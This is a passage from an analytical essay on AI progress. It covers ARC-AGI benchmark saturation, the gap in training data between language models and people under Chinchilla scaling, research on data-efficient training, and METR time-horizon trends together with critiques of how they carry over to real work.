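Later results favoured the reply, at least as a forecast of scores. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3, ARC-AGI-2 about one year before observers called it saturated, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months before Astra reached 99.9%. These periods shortened partly because the tests drew more effort. By 2025 the benchmark was famous, the prizes were large and companies were reporting their scores at product launches. The ARC-AGI-3 result also depends on the more favourable harness; on the standard one, the best score after more than eight months is 81.2%. And because the foundation aims each version at what current systems cannot do, scores start near zero and will rise whenever systems overcome that particular weakness, whether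 or not progress in general has sped up.

### What each result was supposed to mean

In 2019, Chollet wrote that a human-level solver of his puzzles would make it possible to program an AI from a handful of demonstrations, across a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it to the AI pioneer Allen Newell's hopes for chess. He also noted that nobody had shown that scores on the puzzles predicted success at anything else. When o3 came close to human level on the puzzles, ARC Prize said it was not yet AGI, since it still failed some easy ones, and expected it to struggle with the second version of the test. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that the test had shown exactly when reasoning systems arrived, a technology it ranked with the invention of language models, but that AGI still needed new ideas.

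The benchmark succeeded as an early sign, though of something narrower than AGI. The foundation credits the first two versions with marking the advances that led to useful coding agents. But The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that companies will optimise for any target with prize money attached, and that the result was specialised reasoning machines. Aguilera Briones warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence.

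The foundation was more exact about the third version, which a system would beat by matching people's action efficiency on private games it had not seen before. In the same paper, the foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach". Less than six months later, ARC Prize announced that Astra had surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency.

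Efficient learning of unfamiliar games was closer than a score below 1% had suggested. But the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra's result is evidence about efficiency in small games with a few controls, and it barely tests the range of skills Astra can learn. The news site EconoTimes (2026) adds that the score doesn't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work.

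The foundation had said from the start that the gap between AI and people would keep changing, so the benchmark would need new versions. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, whose tasks will require systems to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

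## The gap in training data between language models and people

The ARC-AGI-3 games measure how fast a model learns after its developers have finished training it. That training uses far more text than anyone could read. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies have improved their models mainly by adding more and better data, and he doubts that the models now learn much more from each piece of data than they used to. If he is right, models have improved quickly for years while their learning speed has barely changed.

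Patel counts reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. A model attempts a task many times, a checker picks out the successful attempts, and the model trains on those. This only works if the model sometimes succeeds, so companies also pay experts to write worked examples. Patel cites job advertisements for people who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who draft realistic securities filings. Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts and that a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

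Patel also notes that models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models by only about four months. Competitors can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface but can't see how its developers trained it, so Patel infers that data matter more than method. That inference is shaky because methods also spread through papers and staff who change jobs.

Experiments give firmer but indirect support. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient in its use of computation between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the main innovations of that period from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations contributed less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from algorithms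 whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Better algorithms therefore mainly helped developers who could afford very large runs. These figures measure computation, and a method can save computation without saving data.

### Counting words, miles and hours

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Microsoft AI (2026), for instance, reports 30 trillion for its model MAI-Thinking-1.

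| Training data | Tokens | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 1,500 |
| Low end of Patel's range | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 30 trillion | 150,000 |
| High end of Patel's range | 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

The human figure is rough. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a computer science teacher's web page on AI hype, calculates that a child could hear at most 105 million words by the age of four, and suggests the true number is 10 to 100 times lower. Tokens are also slightly shorter than words on average. These corrections hardly matter, because the smallest current ratio is 50,000.

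For driving, the ratio depends much more on what is counted. Patel says that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles using its driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 333 million hours, or 17 million times the teenager's 20 hours of practice. The ratio drops to about 3,600 if all of the teenager's roughly 93,000 waking hours are counted. Waymo's cars have driven only about 200 million miles without a driver, which at the same speed is about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Miles driven are also a poor measure of miles needed, because a company keeps collecting data after its software has stopped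 learning much from it.

Patel's robot example may be the most telling, though it has no such ratio. A person can learn within hours to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control. Companies have recorded millions of hours of people controlling robots this way, but robots that learn from these recordings still can't do complex, open-ended jobs.

### Why size alone would not close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token, so a model as large as the brain might need no more text than a person does. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of a leading model, which Patel puts at roughly 5 trillion parameters.

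A formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Chinchilla, makes it possible to check this. Its researchers trained over 400 models and fitted the results with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss on new text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text can't be predicted exactly. The researchers fitted the constants A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 to their results. The middle term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last term is the loss added by having too little data.

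Training takes about 6ND calculations. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between N and D would give a lower loss for the same number of calculations. At that point, a 1% increase in N lowers the loss exactly as much as a 1% increase in D, so

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times the data penalty. Now give the model unlimited parameters. The size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it started. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that produces this larger penalty, then

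D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large model would still need between an eighth and a ninth of the data, a saving that Patel rounds to tenfold. This fraction depends only on the two exponents, because A, B, E and the size of the budget cancel out. At the low end of Patel's range, 10 trillion tokens would shrink to 1.2 trillion, still about 6,000 times a person's 200 million.

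The exponents are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, found that the published constants were rounded and biased. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text and got 0.353 for both exponents, which lowers the saving to about sevenfold.

A more important assumption is that the model starts out compute-optimal, which few models now are. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median model with 1 to 10 billion parameters now trains on 1,040. Developers do this because a small model is cheaper to run, and extra text can make up for its size. Under the original constants, a 5-billion-parameter model trained at that ratio could reach the same loss with a fortieth of the data if it had unlimited parameters.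 Some of the gap therefore comes from a business decision to keep models small. But for a model with Patel's 5 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 2.4, and growing to the size of the brain would reduce it to about 17 trillion tokens.

The formula also adds the two penalties as if they were independent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that this fits badly when data are scarce, because a shortage of data hurts large models more than small ones. Huang and colleagues fitted a formula that links the two penalties. With their constants, and ignoring repeated data, the calculation above gives a saving of about fivefold, which makes increasing model size look even less likely to close the gap.

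Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The calculation supports only the narrower claim that enlarging today's models, trained in today's way, would not close the gap. It can't rule out a better way of training, because the curve was fitted to only one. Equal loss also doesn't mean equal ability. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, notes that even GPT-2 probably predicts the next token better than people do, though it is far less capable than a person at almost everything else. The formula gives the amount of text one model needs to match another, but there is no known value of the loss, L, at which a model would match a person.

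### Evolution, the senses and what a trained model already knows

Evolution might have done the brain's pretraining. Patel replies that the genome can hold only about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. Even his figure for the genome is too high, since about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each come to 750 megabytes, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. *AI Learning Efficiency* adds that genes do not vary with the language a child grows up speaking, so whatever they supply must work equally well for all languages.

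That rules out inheriting a large store of knowledge, but Patel accepts that evolution could still have passed on something compact, such as a better learning rule, or drives like curiosity that direct a child's attention to useful things. Counting this inheritance would make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't make current training methods more efficient, because developers would still have to find the equivalent.

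Another objection is that people learn from much more than words. Patel estimates that including sight, sound and touch would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the ratio falls to between 100 and 2,000. In raw bits, people receive more data than models do. In 2006, Koch and colleagues used recordings of guinea-pig retinas to estimate that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, one eye would send 250 terabytes over the roughly 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12, while 40 trillion tokens of text take up about 80 terabytes.

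Most of those bits are repetition, however. Someone who looks at the same room for an hour learns little after the first minute. Gwern and Patel point out that people who are born blind or deaf can be as intelligent as anyone else. Blindness is the better example, because a deaf child who grows up with sign language still takes in plenty of language. Blind people show that a person can do without most of the visual bits. But unlike a model trained only on text, blind children also handle objects, move around and talk to people about what they touch.

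Children can also choose what to learn, which in theory could greatly reduce the data they need. But Gwern is unimpressed by their choices, since many children watch the same video hundreds of times.

The most serious objection is that the comparison counts a language model's pretraining but not a person's earlier experience. As in the Atari tests, the person brings knowledge that the program lacks. A teenager begins driving lessons with 16 years of experience of objects, roads and other people. Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much such experience helps. They redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, enemies or keys, and the time people needed to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. On this view, one should compare a person learning a new skill with a language model that has already finished its pretraining. Such a model can often use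 an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result also suggests that pretrained models can learn new tasks quickly.

Patel answers that even after pretraining, models need a lot of data to learn a new skill. AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each new skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. Patel infers this from what companies buy and gives no measurement of how many examples a trained model needs. Companies may buy so many examples because they want a model to handle nearly every customer's request correctly, or because what a model learns from a prompt doesn't last. Still, if a few demonstrations were enough to teach a lasting skill, the companies would presumably have stopped paying for thousands.

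A fairer test for driving would give a program the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, from video, games and books, followed by 30 hours of driving. No existing program can learn to drive this way, and one that could would probably have saved car companies a great deal of work. Hardware is part of the problem. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, and under the Chinchilla formula a smaller model needs more data to reach the same performance.

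### Attempts to learn more from less text

Until recently, developers had little reason to use text sparingly. That is changing because each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, limits models' training text to roughly the amount of language a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which allow up to 10 million and up to 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that winning models outscored Meta's Llama 2 on the competition's tests, although Llama 2 had trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The tests mostly concern grammar, which a model can learn from much less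 text than history, law or programming, so the result doesn't show that models can get by with 20,000 times less data in general. Entrants who arranged the text from easy to hard, as a school does, gained little.

Kim and colleagues trained their models on 200 million tokens, the same number Patel gives for a human upbringing, with as much computation as they could use. Repeating the text helped at first, but the models eventually began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. A stronger penalty on large parameters stopped this; for the largest models, it was 30 times the usual setting. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. From the trend in their results, they estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best loss these changes could reach with unlimited computation. In further training on mathematical text,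 averaged models trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens did better than the standard method with 73 billion.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with 100 million tokens. They saved a copy every two passes through the text instead of training each model from scratch. Most copies also learned to imitate the previous copy's predictions, and the researchers used a small set of unseen text to set each copy's weight in the final average. After 960 passes in total, the combined model did as well as an ordinary small model would with about 12.9 times the data.

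| Work | Different tokens in training | Saving in data | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 200 million | 5.17x | Tuned standard method, unlimited computation |
| Mandal and colleagues, 2026 | 100 million | 12.9x | An ordinary small model |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 200–400 million | about 1.3x | A method with the stronger penalty |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | up to 400 per parameter (not counting those that encode tokens) | up to 1.9x | Standard model of the same size, equal passes |

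The results of 5.17 and 12.9, reported nine months apart, have different starting points, so they don't establish a doubling time of about seven months. Mandal and colleagues also tested a plain average of eight separately trained models, which already reduced the data needed about tenfold. Compared with that average, their new ideas contributed a factor of 1.3, the same as Xu and colleagues got by hiding random words in the training text. Much as with Rainbow on Atari, most of the saving came from known techniques that nobody had tuned for this purpose.

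The gains in the table can't be multiplied together either, and some hold only under certain conditions. For example, Huang and colleagues feed the model's internal state at each token into its processing of the next. This saves data if the model's size is fixed, but a slightly larger ordinary model did even better with the same training computation and text.

Nearly all of this work uses small models and little text. Kim and colleagues expect their saving to persist with more data, but nobody has shown a 12.9-fold saving on 10 trillion tokens. If it held at that scale, the gap would shrink from a factor of 50,000 to about 3,900, and closing the rest would take another 12 doublings of sample efficiency. At the rate Dorner measured for Atari, those would take 10 to 18 years, and progress on Atari slowed soon after Dorner measured it. The saving also requires a lot of computation and 960 passes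 through the same text, which no person makes. The recent results weaken Patel's claim that sample efficiency has hardly improved, at least as a claim about what researchers know how to do, though it may still be right about how companies train their largest models.

### Whether a slow learner could still become AGI

Patel thinks current AI can still be useful despite the gap. A company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of conversations, whereas a person who had to read all the public code on the internet before writing a decent program would never earn back the cost of the training. If teaching a model an accounting task cost $500 million and customers used the skill 10 billion times, the training would add five cents to the cost of each use.

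This works best for tasks that many people do in much the same way. Other jobs involve problems every day that are unlike anything in the training data, and Patel considers software engineering one of them. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. The share of the economy that slow-learning models could take over therefore depends on how much of people's work is routine, which nobody has measured well.

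According to Patel, the companies plan to deal with the remaining jobs by automating AI research and having the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. Slow learners can discover how to make a fast one, just as engineers who can't fly design aircraft, though one reader called the plan circular. Research on data efficiency also suits current models unusually well, because an experiment on 100 million tokens is small by industry standards and ends with a single number that shows whether the idea worked. Patel left the question open in June, but by November expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

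Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disagrees with the whole plan, arguing that systems, like people, get good at what they practise, and that most work offers nothing to practise on. Code is an exception because the text is the work. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job step by step, so a system that learned a thousand times more from each example would still have no examples to learn from. As Reed puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning a start-up's second large round of investment. He compares training on descriptions of work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess, and gives the example of the card game *Dominion*, which Anthropic's Claude can discuss well but plays less well.

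Reed thinks simulated practice would not solve this, because an AI system confined to a data centre can't tell whether its simulation is accurate. He notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. Some information, such as whether customers will buy a product, doesn't exist until people act. He therefore expects broad superhuman ability to come from years of using AI throughout the economy, even if AI research is automated much sooner.

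Reed's argument is persuasive for systems that never leave the data centre. But a system working in a real firm starts to get examples, so it matters a great deal how many it needs. A new manager has no record of the firm's future negotiations either, but becomes useful after a few months. A system that learned as quickly could do the same, and share what it learned with every copy of itself. Reed replies that researchers can't develop such a system without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That may well slow them down, but it is less clear that it would stop them, because they could borrow problems from a few willing companies long before most of the economy had adopted AI.

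*AI Learning Efficiency* argues that the gap is a sign that AGI is not close, because a system that learns badly lacks an important part of general intelligence. That argument depends on defining AGI by how well it learns. If AGI is defined by the work it can do, the gap has been a poor guide to progress. Between GPT-3 and MAI-Thinking-1, the ratio of a model's training text to a person's grew a hundredfold, while language models went from completing short passages to doing skilled work.

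## METR's time horizon: a doubling time that has shortened

The best-known measure of how fast AI models are improving comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests them. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best models' time horizon was about 50 minutes in early 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026.

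People often use METR's chart of these horizons to argue that AGI is near. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and people who share the chart often suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. That conclusion follows only if the growth continues and success on METR's tasks carries over to other kinds of work.

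### How METR finds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them from software work. One task, which takes people three seconds, is to pick the shell script from a list of four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. The longest tasks take around 30 hours.

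METR has people with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and defines a task's length as the average time of the successful attempts. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. AI agents then try the same tasks, and a program scores their work. Each agent is a language model plus software that lets it run commands and see the results.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

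p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so p is 50%.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope, β, of about 0.86. With that slope, the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp cutoff. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour completes 80% of 12-minute tasks, 20% of 5-hour tasks and 6% of 25-hour tasks.

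The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, though it is easily misread as the time a model can work unattended. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model may need much less or much more time than that to do a task that takes a person 4 hours and 50 minutes.

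METR plots the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Unlike a benchmark score, a horizon isn't capped at 100%, but METR can't measure it well beyond the length of its longest tasks.

### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR's revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and updated 53 others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

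| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3x |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6x |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10x |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17x |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10x |

At the seven-month doubling time in the first row, a one-hour horizon grows to 3.3 hours in a year and 11 hours in two. At the 3.6-month doubling time in the last row, it grows to 10 hours in a year and about 100 in two. Starting from the 50 minutes of March 2025, the slower rate would have given about 6 hours by November 2026, and the faster rate about 39. METR reported 27 hours, which is much closer to the faster rate's figure.

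Some of the apparent acceleration comes from changes in the tasks. When METR revised them, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Even on the original tasks alone, though, growth is faster among later models.

Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may also not add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

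GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the growth over the next two years came from crossing this easy stretch. The best models were past it by early 2025. On the revised tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. That is a doubling about every 3.7 months, which an easy stretch can't explain, because Fithian found that difficulty rises almost steadily over this range.

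It is less clear that the doubling time is still shrinking. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. A single switch to faster exponential growth fits the results at least as well as a doubling time that keeps shrinking. Extrapolating a shrinking doubling time soon gives far longer horizons than extrapolating a constant 3.6 months.

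Estimates over short periods are also unstable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by then, but concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes at the time, and later at 214 minutes on the revised tasks.

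### Why recent horizons are so uncertain

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

| Model | Estimated horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
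| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12.5 |

The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 equals the estimate for Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier. Taken alone, the new result is compatible with anything from no progress to a twelvefold gain. The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than either estimate, because both models attempted many of the same tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI, both estimates are too high.

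The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 completed nearly all the tasks METR had. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that people needed eight hours or less for most of the original tasks. The January revision had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long a person would take on the rest.

Long tasks are scarce because timing people on them is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks, but again with estimated human times.

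Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thought, all the horizons double, but the doubling time stays the same.

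An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had assigned stronger people to its harder tasks. If METR had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, so recent horizons would be too low and the true growth would be faster than reported.

Faster growth also makes errors in the estimated time horizon matter less for forecasts. An error of a factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date of any milestone by just over four months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and by more than eight months if it doubles every seven.

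### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Kwa and colleagues originally projected that the time horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. From 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach that length in about nine and a half months at the current rate, or about eighteen months at the old one. Both results are earlier than the original range, but they depend on growth continuing.

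In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a levelling-off fitted METR's data as well as exponential growth did. They first fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell in June 2025, eight months before they published.

A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, so this forecast implies a ceiling of twice the time horizon at that point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, which would put the ceiling between 3 and 5 hours. METR has since measured horizons several times that long, so the single curve was wrong, although it had fitted the earlier data more closely than METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues had warned that the comparison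 of fits wasn't fair, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different kinds of error.

Their main proposal divides a model's ability into two components:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base component covers what a model gains from size, data and ordinary training. The reasoning component covers what it gains from training as a reasoning model, and is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes.

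The two components multiply, so if each doubles every year, the horizon quadruples every year. Once one levels off, the horizon only doubles each year, and once both level off, it stops growing. A series of such components, each taking off as the previous one flattens, can look like steady exponential growth for a long time. Ge and colleagues estimated that the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning component would pass its own in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, they expected the horizon to fall behind METR's trend from about July 2026.

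METR's November results show no sign of this slowdown, but they came only about four months after the two forecasts separated, and a trend line that is also fitted to earlier models would be slow to show it. The two-component model is also hard to refute, because if horizons keep growing, its defenders can say that a new breakthrough has arrived and add a third component. Its most useful implication is that a forecaster who extends METR's line is also predicting more advances on the scale of reasoning models.

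*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, gives a more specific reason for a slowdown. It attributes the jump from about 3x a year to about 10x a year to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. In a hypothetical example, a company that spends 1% of its training computation on reinforcement learning could increase that amount fiftyfold by raising the share to 50%, without buying more chips. After that, it could at most double the amount again before further growth required a larger total budget.

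Tuning Rainbow on Atari produced a similar burst, which ended when the easy gains ran out. The pattern of gains also fits a temporary boost, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Such a boost can still matter a great deal if it lasts long enough. According to the same commentary, the current pace suggests AGI within a few years, even though that pace will probably slow.

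### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and need much less background knowledge than a typical task in the middle of a larger project. A one-month horizon would mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled outsider a month from written instructions. It wouldn't show that the model would get better at a job after a month in it. Patel's slow learner, trained on enormous amounts of code, could have a very long horizon. The measure is evidence of AGI mainly if AGI is defined by the work a system can do.

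Even then, software may be a misleading sample of that work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the solver works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is good evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest problems. However, even the messy tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison couldn't cover work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

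The November update includes such work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. A count of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs get better, as with the all-or-nothing scores on *CL-bench*. The results show that models' judgment is behind their coding, but not yet how fast it is catching up.

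METR (2026) found the same contrast when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR returned to that subject with far more internal information in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

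If AGI were near, long horizons on software tasks would almost certainly appear first. But they could also appear when AGI was still far off, because companies can train models directly on work that a computer can check. Long horizons on these tasks are therefore only modest evidence that AGI is near. An equally fast rise in horizons on tasks that require judgment would be much stronger evidence, because companies have no comparably easy way to produce it.

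### Twelve minutes inside OpenAI

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that METR's horizons don't carry over to real work. He compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI agents do research tasks inside those companies. His METR figures are estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

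The 26.7 hours is close to METR's figure of 27 hours, but METR's figure is for 50% success. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long, METR's measurement implies about 5.4 hours at 80%, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The larger ratios are therefore due in large part to the conversion from ECI and to comparing different models, though a gap of around thirtyfold remains.

OpenAI's results look better at 50%. Naam's source is OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that, without human help, agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The 50% horizon must then be around two or three hours. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks of up to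 a few days. That is compatible with a three-hour horizon if "able" means that the agent succeeds some of the time. With the slope that Kwa and colleagues found, an agent with that horizon would complete about one in seven tasks that take a person three working days.

Much of the remaining difference could come from whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on real fixes to METR's own software, and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Measured in contractors' time, the agents' success was consistent with their horizons on the benchmark, which is METR's best answer to the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers take, a 27-hour horizon on METR's scale would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours on OpenAI's, about what the company found.

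That doesn't explain why the 80% horizon is so short. At OpenAI it is perhaps a fifteenth of the 50% horizon, compared with a fifth on METR's tasks. One reply to Naam, which he addresses in an addendum, is that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. METR made sure a person had completed each of its original tasks at least once, but nobody can do that for research still in progress.

A few impossible tasks would make a large difference. Suppose that 15% of OpenAI's tasks are impossible, and that an agent has a five-hour horizon on the rest. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones, and with METR's usual slope it can do that only if they take 12 minutes or less. It would still complete half of all tasks that take 3.3 hours. Both results are close to OpenAI's, though the 15% is invented.

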